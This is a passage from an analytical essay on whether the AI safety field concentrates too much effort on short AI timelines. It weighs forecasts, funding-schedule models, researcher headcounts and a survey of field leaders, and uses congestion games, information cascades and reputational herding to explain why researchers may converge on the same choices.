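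Their range of 30 to 50 per cent comes from these estimates. The future is worth 29 per cent more on 2035 timelines than on 2027 timelines by Taylor's figures, and 54 per cent more by MacAskill's.

Most of the difference comes from the last two hurdles, which are the hardest to estimate. If only the first two counted, 2035 would be ahead by about 4 per cent on Taylor's figures and 6 per cent on MacAskill's. Taylor described her numbers for the last two as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill felt particularly unsure about the fourth. Concentration of power lowers the third estimate as well as the first, because if only 100 people hold power, they are less likely to include some with good values.

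Very late arrival looks worse again, mainly because China and other authoritarian states would probably have more influence. By MacAskill's figures, the future is worth 58 per cent more on 2035 timelines than on 2045 timelines. Forethought gives 93 per cent for Taylor, but her four estimates for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note, which would reduce the difference to about 75 per cent. One reader objected that the paper hardly explains why the United States would lose its lead. It does give some reasons, including that China might learn to make advanced chips at home and can expand industrial production quickly.

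These differences would weaken the timing argument but not overturn it. Suppose the planner with 500 people thought the future would be worth 54 per cent more if AI came at the far date. If second-decade work were fully useful and returns were logarithmic, she would still assign 394 people to preparing for the near date in the first decade. If she thought the future would be worth 29 per cent more, she would assign 437.

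### Different advice for researchers and funders

The note recommends different timelines for different people. MacAskill and Taylor think researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can immediately start direct work against takeover should plausibly focus on short timelines. They think funders working against takeover should focus on timelines closer to 2035, and people trying to improve a future without takeover should tentatively plan for longer timelines, such as 2045.

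The advice to funders rests on an expected shortage of skilled people. If AI comes very soon, there will be too few of them and little time to train more, so tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well. With more time, funders can build organisations and pay for larger projects. A slower takeoff could also give them a long period to use AI systems of about human ability, under human control, for the most important work. Funders could expand this labour far more easily than a human team.

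For people trying to make the future better if AI does not take over, the main reason to favour scenarios where AI arrives late is that takeover is less likely in them. MacAskill and Taylor expect these scenarios to have more safety work, more accumulated knowledge and a slower takeoff. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60 per cent in an early scenario and 80 per cent in a late one, the same improvement would have a third more expected value in the late one. They are unsure whether people could improve the future more in early or late scenarios. People working later would understand the problems better, but the safety community would probably have less influence over AI projects, especially if governments took control of them or China took the lead.

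The field's growth can be a reason to prioritise either short or long timelines. MacAskill and Taylor report that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates it would be two to six times as large after eight more years. A researcher deciding where she is most needed can take this as a reason to prepare for short timelines, because many others will be available later. A funder who can invest money or pay for recruitment has a reason to prepare for long timelines, because she can cause some of the growth.

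The authors warn against relying on their numbers. They first expected the future to be worth most on the longest timelines, until they considered China's growing influence. They now think that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have favoured short timelines. They consider the idea of takeover impact more important than the numbers.

### Projects that need five years

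The chance that transformative AI arrives early reduces the value of slow projects, but often by less than people assume. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord uses the example of a book, which needs about five years to be planned, written, published and read widely enough to matter. He sees a one in five chance of transformative AI in that time, so a book would keep about 80 per cent of the expected value it would have with no deadline.

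Ord used to think there was no time for another book after *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, but now believes he gave that argument too much weight. He also points to Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord thinks the field underrates work that takes five years or more, such as founding a research field, completing a doctorate or training students. His examples are successes, and he does not say how many similar projects failed.

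Ord also accepts a version of the timing argument, that direct work is more valuable today because AI safety is likely to be more neglected now than later. This advantage can exceed the loss from the chance that a slow project finishes too late. He guesses that if a person's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it would remain the best about half the time after accounting for these effects.

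In a separate comment, Ord worked out how much of a portfolio's effort should go to research that later events may make unnecessary. If returns are logarithmic, work with a 50 per cent chance of becoming unnecessary should get half as much total effort as equally important work without that risk. Work with a 90 per cent chance should still get a tenth as much. The same arithmetic applies to work that may finish too late. Other things being equal, a project with a 20 per cent chance of missing the deadline should get 80 per cent as much effort as one that is certain to meet it.

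Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with many of Ord's points but replied that most people should focus on short timelines. He puts about a 25 per cent chance on full automation of AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50 per cent within five. If full automation were the deadline for Ord's book, the book would keep half its value instead of 80 per cent. A five-year project would then have to be twice as good as one that had its effect immediately, compared with 1.25 times as good on Ord's figures. Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than the next, so many slow projects would be worth doing on either set of figures, and the disagreement about dates doesn't fully explain why they give different advice.

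The rest comes from leverage. Besides neglectedness, Greenblatt gives three reasons why effort should achieve more if AI comes soon:

- People can tailor their work more easily to a world that has changed little.
- Short timelines are riskier, and he expects most kinds of work to have more leverage in riskier worlds.
- People planning for the near future think more concretely, which he expects to reduce biases in their reasoning.

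The point about tailoring is the same as Cotton-Barratt's B. His colleagues' median estimate for B was only 1.5, and one of the five estimates was 0.5. Greenblatt acknowledges that the second reason depends on his views about how large the risks are and which work reduces them most. That reason also applies mainly to preventing takeover, since a high risk of takeover lowers the value of improving the future in other ways. He offers no evidence for the third reason, and concrete plans can make people too confident in one scenario.

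Greenblatt adds that work for short timelines tends to remain useful if AI comes later. The counterargument he finds most persuasive is that a large part of the field should perhaps be improving futures in which AI does not take over, and that such work may have more leverage on longer timelines. He does not currently accept either claim, but he is very uncertain. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively accept the claim about leverage. The dispute therefore depends as much on how the field should divide its work between takeover and what comes after as it does on forecasts.

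People who focus on short timelines can still support slow investments. Greenblatt has also argued that funders and others give too little support to building a community of people who want to protect the long-term future. He values such people because they are flexible and try hard to do what matters most.

### How fast to spend the money

The timing problem differs for funders because money they do not spend this year can grow. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on safety research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. As research and influence accumulate, the chance of a good outcome rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The program searches for the spending schedule with the best overall chance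 of success, given the user's beliefs about when AGI will arrive.

The table shows the average share of the fund that Cook and Corlouer found it best to spend each year from 2022 to 2030, or the range where they give more than one figure.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
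| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

They estimated that the field was then spending at most 3 per cent a year. Faster spending was therefore better in every case, including those in which AGI came late, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the date. If the problem was of medium difficulty, the best schedule did 39 per cent better than spending 4 per cent a year when the median date for AGI was 2030, and 12 per cent better when it was 2050. If the problem was hard and the median was 2050, the gain was less than 2 per cent.

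A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near and slower spending if it is far away, probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder with decades to wait can let the money grow until it can reach the steep part of the curve, but a funder who expects AGI in 2030 has no time to save.

Cook and Corlouer also looked for cases where a funder should prepare for the less likely arrival date. A funder who expects AGI soon should only occasionally save for a late arrival. Saving can make sense if success is unlikely now but a few decades of preparation would greatly improve the odds, and if little else is likely to make the later effort useless. A funder who expects AGI late should sometimes spend heavily now, for example if influence over developers is essential and will soon become much more expensive.

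The figures depend on about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". They based their estimate of the available money on $32.3 billion in wealth, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried and his crypto exchange FTX. FTX collapsed weeks after they published. In their model a smaller fund should spend a smaller share each year, so the loss weakens the case for the highest spending rates. They also assumed returns to spending stay the same over time, although they knew funders were short of good projects and of staff to assess them. A funder who tried to spend 35 per cent a year might run into the limits that MacAskill and Taylor describe.

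Cook and Corlouer think their model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines, is how it treats safety research that other people would do anyway. The model does not represent this research separately, although it is central to the case for putting short timelines first, because there will be more of it if AI comes late. They suggest representing it roughly as a higher discount rate, which makes the best schedule spend faster. A fuller model might therefore favour early spending more strongly.

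The funder in Cook and Corlouer's model also cannot change when AI arrives. They expected that funders could not delay a near arrival enough to change the results much, but thought they might have more success delaying a distant one. A commenter on Ord's Forethought essay argued that more people should try to delay AI's arrival. The shorter the timelines, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment in time, and the more attractive slowing AI down becomes.

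## How the field's effort is spread today

The earlier examples used an invented split of 400 researchers into teams of 380 and 20. Nobody appears to have published the count of effort by timeline that Delaney suggested, so the available evidence is indirect. Several people have counted researchers and papers by subject, the organisers of a meeting of field leaders asked those leaders where more effort should go, and well-informed observers have given their impressions.

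### People and papers by research area

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 1,100 full-time-equivalent people worked on AI safety, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on governance, advocacy and other non-technical matters. McAleese listed the organisations he could find and estimated the staff of each. His entries for technical groups still active in 2025 add up to 614 people, after removing the smaller of two entries for the same organisation.

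| Technical area | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous or mixed | 200 | 33% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations (testing what AI systems can do and how they behave) | 100 | 16% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 13% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| AI control (getting useful work from AI that may be misaligned, while preventing sabotage) | 11 | 2% |
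| Systems of several AI agents | 11 | 2% |
| Agent foundations (the mathematics of idealised goal-directed agents) | 8 | 1% |
| Everything else | 30 | 5% |

On the non-technical side, he listed 223 people in governance, 161 in research, 79 in advocacy and 26 in forecasting and watchdog groups.

These figures are rough. An academic researcher objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations and so missed many who do such work elsewhere, and McAleese agreed. He may also have overcounted in places, since someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. McAleese also put each organisation in a single category. All 40 people he counted at Anthropic appear under interpretability, although Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 13 safety-related teams there, only one of them for interpretability.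 As much as a third of the interpretability total could be miscounted for that reason alone.

The definition of safety work matters even more. Arb Research, a consultancy, estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means repeatedly adjusting a model in response to its outputs to improve its behaviour. Most are on the teams that prepare AI companies' models for release. Counting the whole group would nearly double the technical field. A narrower definition gives a much smaller number. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg opinion column, roughly estimates that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight".

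The counts also go out of date quickly. By one estimate from spring 2026, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in technical AI safety this year, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field, though not all of the fellows will stay in it.

Papers are spread across topics in a similar way to people. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* has about 770 entries for papers and posts under its research agendas, covering the year to November 2025. About 29 per cent of the entries concern ways to train, monitor or control current models without looking inside them. Interpretability accounts for 26 per cent, evaluations and deliberate attacks on models for 24 per cent, and theory for 8 per cent. A paper can appear under more than one agenda, and the review covers only public work. A reader found that three of the listed papers do not exist.

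### Why research areas do not reveal timelines

None of these categories corresponds to an arrival date for transformative AI. Within interpretability, some researchers use simple tools to tackle specific safety problems in existing models, which could help if transformative AI came in 2028. Others try to work out completely how a neural network computes its answers, which may take much longer to produce useful results. Both groups appear in the same row of the table. Governance likewise includes both drafting a bill for the current Congress and laying the groundwork for a treaty.

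People doing the same work may also disagree about how soon it is needed. One evaluator may test AI agents because she expects them to automate AI research within two years, while a colleague may run the same tests to start a series of measurements that will be useful for twenty years. Counting job titles would place both on the same timeline, but surveying their beliefs would place them on different ones.

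Besides labelling each agenda by subject, Arb Research classified it by the alignment problems it could help with, its research approach and how optimistic its assumptions are, according to its *Methodology*. It did not record when an agenda would need to succeed. Measuring effort by timeline would require estimating how much of each project's value would remain if transformative AI came in two, ten or twenty years, then weighting those estimates by the people and money involved.

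Research area is a better guide to the kind of AI people are preparing for. Half of the technical researchers on McAleese's list work on interpretability, evaluations or language-model safety, and he describes the miscellaneous category as mostly empirical work too. Agent foundations, which does not depend on how an AI is built, has 8 people, and one researcher works on AI modelled on the human brain.

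*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) traces how this came about through 323 recorded events, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations. Foundations and strategy made up 67 per cent of the events from 2005 to 2013 but only 6 per cent of those since 2024, while technical safety rose to about 60 per cent. The early share is based on only nine events, and the records are much fuller for recent years. Still, the headcounts and paper counts are also consistent with most technical researchers now preparing for AI that resembles today's models.

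There is good evidence that AI safety research is concentrated on language models, but that concentration is only weak evidence of a focus on short timelines. A person who thinks language models will lead to transformative AI in 2040 could reasonably choose much of the same research as someone who expects it in 2028.

### What leaders of the field want more of

Opinions about strategy are easier to collect than data on who does what. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts about the field's overall strategy, conducted partly because many of their ideas had not been written down. Such interviews show what people believe the field should do, which may be quite different from their daily work.

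The most relevant recent survey comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in work on existential risk, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees about timelines, risk and priorities, and 59 people agreed to have their answers published. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs, better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. Twenty-two per cent of respondents thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2030, and 73 per cent thought so by 2035. Some said their dates would be one to three years earlier if the question covered only work done on computers.

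The organisers then asked whether the community should put more or less effort into each type of risk at the current margin, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The result was clearest for takeover by people using AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. The mean score was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents (73 per cent) wanted more effort on it. Efforts to make a future without catastrophe as good as possible scored +0.51.

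AI takeover had a mean score of −0.14, and the lean towards less effort came almost entirely from people with longer timelines. Respondents who put the 50 per cent date at 2032 or earlier leaned towards more effort, while those with later dates leaned clearly towards less. This matches the advice of MacAskill and Taylor, who link work against AI takeover to short timelines and work on improving the future to longer ones. The difference between the two groups is more informative than the overall mean, because if answers had a standard deviation of about one point, a mean of −0.14 from 59 people would be hard to distinguish from zero.

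Respondents could also pick up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 per cent. If everyone had made three choices at random, each field would have received about 21 per cent, so technical research was only about six points below chance.

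These answers concern marginal value, not importance. One respondent said that all the risks deserved much more support and that the answers mainly reflected which ones seemed most neglected. A critic of the survey suspected that some people took the question to assume a growing budget and voted for more of nearly everything, while others assumed a fixed budget and had to mark something down.

The same critic's more serious complaint was that the organisers had selected respondents heavily from one cluster of views, common in effective altruism and in certain research offices in Berkeley and Oxford, that represents perhaps 30 per cent of the thinking on AI safety. The organisers had also put memos on the reading list in which prominent members of that cluster urged more work on takeover by people. In what he called an echo chamber, attendees read the memos and answered the survey, and the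 results then appeared as the shared opinion of the field's leaders.

The organiser accepted that the summit selected for concern about existential risk, that its agenda included talks on takeover by people, and that some attendees answered after seeing the agenda and the memos. But the organisers had highlighted particular memos only at the start and soon ranked them by attendees' votes. The organiser thought many people had probably answered before reading any memos, and pointed out that disagreements about how the community used its resources had partly prompted the survey. Comparing early answers with late ones could help settle the dispute, but the organiser did not have full data on who had read what when they answered.

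Another critic named five groups that the selection might miss or underweight:

- people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
- campaigners for a pause in AI development
- academic machine-learning researchers
- researchers on social and multi-agent risks
- people who share the outlook common at Anthropic

An attendee thought about half of these were decently represented. Selection also affects the survey's timelines, because people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become leaders in AI safety. The survey is therefore decent evidence that one influential part of the field thinks the field neglects takeover by people, but poor evidence of what the whole field thinks. It had no question about whether too many people prepare for short timelines.

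### Is the field betting on early arrival?

Ord tentatively thinks the field is betting on early arrival, based on his impression that there are many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview by Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Ord agrees that work for short timelines is more concrete, but rejects blanket advice to choose only projects that produce results within a year or two. He wants people to specialise in different horizons, and worries that they treat one horizon as certain and let everyone else make the same bet.

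Pleas for more work on short timelines are an unreliable measure of how much of it people do. Someone who thinks the field already does mostly this work has little reason to plead for more, so many pleas could be a sign of neglect. People also misjudge what their colleagues believe. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024) reports that alignment researchers generally did not expect AGI within five years but wrongly thought their community did. AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, took this as a possible reason to fund more research that could finish quickly. The surveyed researchers also doubted that current agendas covered the range of plausible approaches well.

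Michael Dickens holds nearly the opposite view to Ord. In a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, he argues that much current AI safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, although forecasts give a 25 to 75 per cent chance that it will arrive within 5 to 10 years. He thinks the field undervalues non-technical work that could pay off quickly, such as writing legislation, briefing officials and showing decision-makers what AI systems can do.

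His main example is policy. He writes that researchers would ideally spend 10 to 20 years building a field and reaching a consensus before advocates promoted it. He cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, of three governance researchers for every governance advocate. McAleese's categories put about twice as many people in research as in advocacy, but another 223 are in a general governance category that could include either.

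The argument depends on treating research as work for long timelines and advocacy as work for short ones, which is often wrong. A researcher can write a plan for a crisis in 2027, and an advocate can spend a decade building a mass movement. Dickens spent only three months on the report, looked closely at just two areas and did not seriously try to measure how much work goes into research compared with policy. His estimate of the field's timing is an informed impression, like Ord's.

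The commenter who told Ord that more people should try to delay AI also disputed his view of how the field spreads its effort. The commenter said that many people study problems other than alignment on the assumption that they have plenty of time, and that almost none of their reports cover how to solve those problems if AI comes soon. If so, these people are failing to hedge against AI coming soon, even if alignment researchers hedge too much.

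Some of the disagreement comes from different cut-offs. Ord worries that the field neglects projects that take five years or more to produce results, while Dickens worries that it does too much work suited to timelines beyond 15 years. Ord wants more projects that mature in eight years, but these may be too quick to be part of the excess Dickens describes. Both could be right if the field has many very quick and very slow projects but few in between, or if technical researchers lean towards early arrival and policy researchers towards late arrival.

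### How far forecasts differ

Even a good count of effort would have to be compared with the probability of each timeline, and forecasts vary widely. In January 2026, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published forecasts for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Both therefore see some chance that superintelligence will not arrive until next century, in which case nearly all the work now aimed at the 2020s would have been aimed at the wrong period.

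Half of the Summit respondents put the 50 per cent date between 2031 and 2036. That range shows only how much their middle estimates differ, and each respondent could still have an interval as wide as Kokotajlo's. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, the corresponding range for full automation of human work ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. Those researchers answered more than two years earlier and considered a more demanding threshold, so the two results are not directly comparable. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the results depend heavily on who answers.

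Opinions about the danger vary even more outside the field. The Summit's respondents gave a median of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, and none gave less than 5 per cent. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, estimates of extinction caused by AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th. The tournament's question did not include disempowerment, but a planner who consulted only the Summit's attendees would hear from almost no one who thinks the risk is small.

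Forecasts also change faster than staff can change jobs. Over five years, the average estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says he recorded a video on why many experts' timelines had lengthened over the previous year, but that opinion was shifting back by the time he published it. A portfolio that matched the forecasts of late 2025 could have looked too focused on long timelines by the following summer, even if nobody had changed jobs.

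### What would count as over-concentration

The field is over-concentrated on early arrival if moving one more person from early-arrival work to late-arrival work would do more good than leaving them where they are. The formula from the two-date example gives a rough threshold above which the share of people working on early arrival is too large. It assumes logarithmic returns, equal stakes at both dates and work that is useful for only one of them.

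The table below shows the best share of people to assign to early arrival today, for three estimates of the chance that AI comes within five years. The estimates are Ord's 20 per cent, the roughly one third implied by the Summit medians, and Greenblatt's 50 per cent, which is for the full automation of AI research. The columns show how much useful work people will do for late arrival after the early date, compared with all the work they do before it.

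| Chance of early arrival | No useful later work | Same amount | Twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 33% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

If 80 per cent of the field were preparing for early arrival, that share would be too high in six of these nine cases and too low in the other three.

Recent growth favours the right-hand side of the table. McAleese found that the number of technical researchers grew by about 21 per cent a year. If that continued until 2038, Ord's median date, researchers would do about 4.6 times as much work in the seven years after 2031 as in the five years before. If all of that later work were useful for late arrival, the best share of today's effort to give to early arrival would be 100 per cent, even on Ord's 20 per cent estimate. If it were only half as useful as work done now, the share would be about 65 per cent. Such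 growth would make the field ten times as large by 2038, which is far from certain, and the calculation leaves out recruitment and projects that have to start early. Still, the calculation shows that even a very lopsided count would not prove that the field is making a mistake.

The published evidence falls well short of that test, because nobody knows whether the share of the field preparing for early arrival is 30 per cent or 90 per cent. Greenblatt claims that work for short timelines usually stays useful later. If he is right, the share is even harder to define, because many people whom a census would count as preparing for 2028 are also preparing for 2038.

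The evidence that effort is concentrated on AI resembling today's language models is stronger, but it does not show that the concentration is excessive. The 8 people in agent foundations may be too few, or the area may not have room for many more. Many Summit respondents think the next person would do more good working on the risk of takeover by people, but no headcount shows how many already work on it. McAleese's categories don't include it, and Arb Research left misuse of AI out of its review.

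## How separate choices end up the same

AI safety researchers choose for themselves which scenarios to work on, but many can still make the same choice. They may act on the same argument without seeing how many others are acting on it. They may treat other people's choices as evidence, or avoid an unusual choice because it would look bad if it failed. Or each may have worked out the right answer alone. These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, but many people making the same choice is strong evidence that it is right only if they reasoned independently.

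### A shared argument without a shared count

In a congestion game, what each person gains from an option depends on how many others choose it, as when drivers choose a road at rush hour. The 400 researchers are playing such a game. Returns are again logarithmic, and the early scenario is three times as important as the late one.

Suppose everyone can see the current numbers, and people move one at a time to whichever team they would add more to. Starting from 380 people on the early team and 20 on the late one, a person who switches to the late team gives up a contribution of 3/380 for one of 1/21, so she moves. Others do the same until the split reaches 300/100, when nobody can do more good by moving. Each move raises the field's total by about as much as it raises the mover's own contribution, so people can't keep switching back and forth, and they reach the best split without anyone coordinating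 them.

Now suppose nobody can see how big each team is. If all 400 assume the teams are equal in size, each concludes that the early scenario is three times as good a place to work, and all 400 join it without copying one another.

Relying on an old count causes a different problem. Suppose the field starts with 200 people on each scenario, and each year 60 people move to the scenario where one more person would do more good according to the latest count. The table shows how many people are on the early scenario each year.

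| Count that people use | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date | 200 | 260 | 320 | 260 | 320 | 260 | 320 | 260 | 320 | 260 |
| One year old | 200 | 260 | 320 | 380 | 320 | 260 | 200 | 260 | 320 | 380 |

When people rely on a year-old count, they keep joining the early team for a year after it passes 300, and keep leaving for a year after it drops below 300. At the peak, with 380 people on the early team and 20 on the late one, one more person would do 6.3 times as much good on the late scenario, but three years later would do three times as much good on the early one. Slower movement would prevent most of this swing. If only 10 people moved each year, the early team would eventually stay between 290 and 310, even with the year-old count.

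There is no count of how many people in AI safety work on each timeline, and newcomers take time to train. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. People who apply because they hear of a shortage may start work after it has eased, and until then a count of current staff would leave them out. Nobody has shown that this has already led to an oversupply.

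### Information cascades

In a congestion game, a crowd gives newcomers a reason to go elsewhere. But a crowd can also attract newcomers, because it suggests that the people in it know something. Two 1992 papers modelled this independently: Banerjee's *A simple model of herd behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An information cascade begins when a person's best choice is to follow those who chose before her, whatever her own evidence suggests.

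Suppose researchers decide one at a time whether to join a new research agenda, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each studies it privately and reaches the right verdict 70 per cent of the time. They can see what earlier researchers chose but not why, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin.

- The first researcher has only her own verdict. If it is favourable, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the agenda is good as (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7, so she joins.
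- The second researcher can tell from her choice that her verdict was favourable. If his is too, he joins. If his is unfavourable, the two verdicts cancel out, the chance returns to 0.5, and he flips a coin.
- The third researcher sees that both have joined, but her own verdict is unfavourable. If the agenda is good, the first researcher joins with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.85 (0.7 for a favourable verdict, plus half of 0.3 for the coin). The chance of what she has seen is then 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.1785. If the agenda is bad, the chance is 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.1365. The probability that the agenda is good is 0.1785 / (0.1785 + 0.1365), or about 0.57, so she joins against her own judgement.

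The third researcher would have joined whether her own verdict was favourable or not, so her choice gives the fourth no information. He is in the same position as she was, so he joins too, as does everyone after him. If the first two both stay out, everyone else stays out for the same reason. If the first two choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third researcher is in the same position as the first.

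Let p be the chance that a private verdict is right. After two people, the chance of a cascade towards the right choice is p(1 + p)/2, and the chance of a cascade towards the wrong one is (1 − p)(2 − p)/2. Otherwise the next two people start the process again, so:

eventual chance of a wrong cascade = (1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

When p is 0.7, the herd is wrong about 25 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than a researcher who ignored everyone else, who would be wrong 30 per cent of the time. If 100 researchers pooled their verdicts and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

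The size of the herd is therefore misleading. An observer should put the chance that the agenda is good at 75 per cent after the first two people join, and still at 75 per cent after a hundred have joined. Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasise that this makes cascades fragile. If a public report that is right 80 per cent of the time found the agenda bad, the chance would drop to 43 per cent, and the next researcher would follow her own verdict again.

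The order of the verdicts also matters. Bikhchandani and Sharma point out in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2001) that two favourable verdicts followed by two unfavourable ones lead everyone to join, while the same four verdicts in the opposite order lead everyone to stay out.

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with draws from one of two urns. Participants each saw a private draw, then guessed in turn which urn it came from and earned money if they were right. When the early guesses made it rational to follow the others, cascades usually formed. The experiment shows that people can behave as the theory predicts when they know how the evidence arises, but people choosing a research agenda rarely know how good their colleagues' evidence is, or whether those colleagues took it from someone else.

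A price can stop a cascade in a market. If the first investor's purchase raises the price enough to reflect her good news, a second investor with bad news will find the investment too expensive and stay out, so his choice reveals his own evidence. Visible crowding could have the same effect in research, since each person who starts working on a scenario reduces what the next would add. But Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a model by Avery and Zemsky in which the price doesn't stop herding, because investors don't know how well informed the others are. Badly informed investors follow one another because each believes the others are better informed.

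### Deference on timelines

Some people in AI safety fear that this has happened with forecasts. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests that few of the people who state a timeline have worked one out themselves. They may treat one another's dates as independent opinions when all of them come from the same ten or so people. The essay warns that this would make people overconfident, and that groups whose members mostly talk to each other could settle on similar dates for no good reason.

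Suppose a researcher averages the forecasts of 30 colleagues. If each forecast is typically off by 10 years and the errors are independent, the average will typically be off by about 1.8 years. If the 30 forecasts come from only ten sources, three from each, the average will typically be off by about 3.2 years. If they all come from one source, it will typically still be off by 10 years.

In October 2022, 91 users of two online forums answered a survey about whom they deferred to on AI timelines. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as anyone else. The organisers had expected less variety and fewer people who relied on their own views, but they suspected that some of the less prominent people named were themselves deferring to the prominent ones. Anyone could take part, and people with their own views may have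 been more eager to answer. One respondent later thought she might have claimed an independent view after mostly picking up the beliefs of people around her.

Deference is also hard to define. One commenter on the essay argued that people often defer without noticing. They hear a technical argument for a date from someone they admire and believe the argument convinced them, when it was mostly the speaker's reputation. The arguments they hear are also filtered, because friends and colleagues tend to repeat the ones they already accept. The author replied that being persuaded by an argument is not deference, even if somebody else thought of it first. By that definition, a community could contain very little deference and still share every mistake in one popular argument.

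Deference can also lead people to the right answer. Another commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him an AI milestone was close. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. He eventually traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, so they were all relying on one person's evidence, but as the head of DeepMind, Hassabis was well placed to know. The milestone arrived about a year later.

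One defence is for people to report the view they would hold without deferring to others. Greenblatt does this to avoid what he calls deference cascades. The probabilities he usually gives, including those for automated AI research, are somewhat closer to his own view than to the view he holds after taking other experts' opinions into account. Deferring makes his forecast a bit wider and moves its median later, but it raises his probability of very short timelines, and he thinks the overall difference is small. He finds the two views hard to separate because he formed his own by talking to many people.

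Bikhchandani and Sharma show why this practice helps everyone else. In their example, investors who care about one another's returns as much as their own act on their private evidence for longer, even when copying would be safer, because later investors can learn from it. In the example of the research agenda, if the first ten people all followed their own verdicts, the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from about 25 per cent to 7. But some of those ten would be making what looked to them like the worse choice. Reporting an independent forecast requires much less sacrifice, because a person can state one view and act on another.

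### Being wrong in company

A person may keep her own opinion and still follow the crowd to protect her reputation. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers can rationally ignore their own information and copy one another's investments, even though this is bad for society. In the model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either skilled or unskilled, and neither the managers nor their employers know which. Skilled managers tend to make the same mistakes because they see parts of the same truth, while unskilled managers' mistakes are unrelated.

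Suppose each manager has an even chance of being skilled, and the investment has an even chance of succeeding. A skilled manager judges it correctly 80 per cent of the time, two skilled managers always agree, and an unskilled manager guesses. An employer who learns both managers' private judgements and the result can then work out the chance that the second manager is skilled:

| | First manager was right | First manager was wrong |
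|---|---|---|
| Second manager was right | 65% | 53% |
| Second manager was wrong | 13% | 46% |

Being wrong alone hurts the second manager's reputation much more than being wrong together with the first. Suppose her judgement conflicts with the first manager's. The two are equally likely to be right, so if she follows her own judgement, employers will on average put the chance that she is skilled at 33 per cent. If employers expect her to copy the first manager, they learn nothing about her when she does, and the figure stays at 50 per cent, so she copies.

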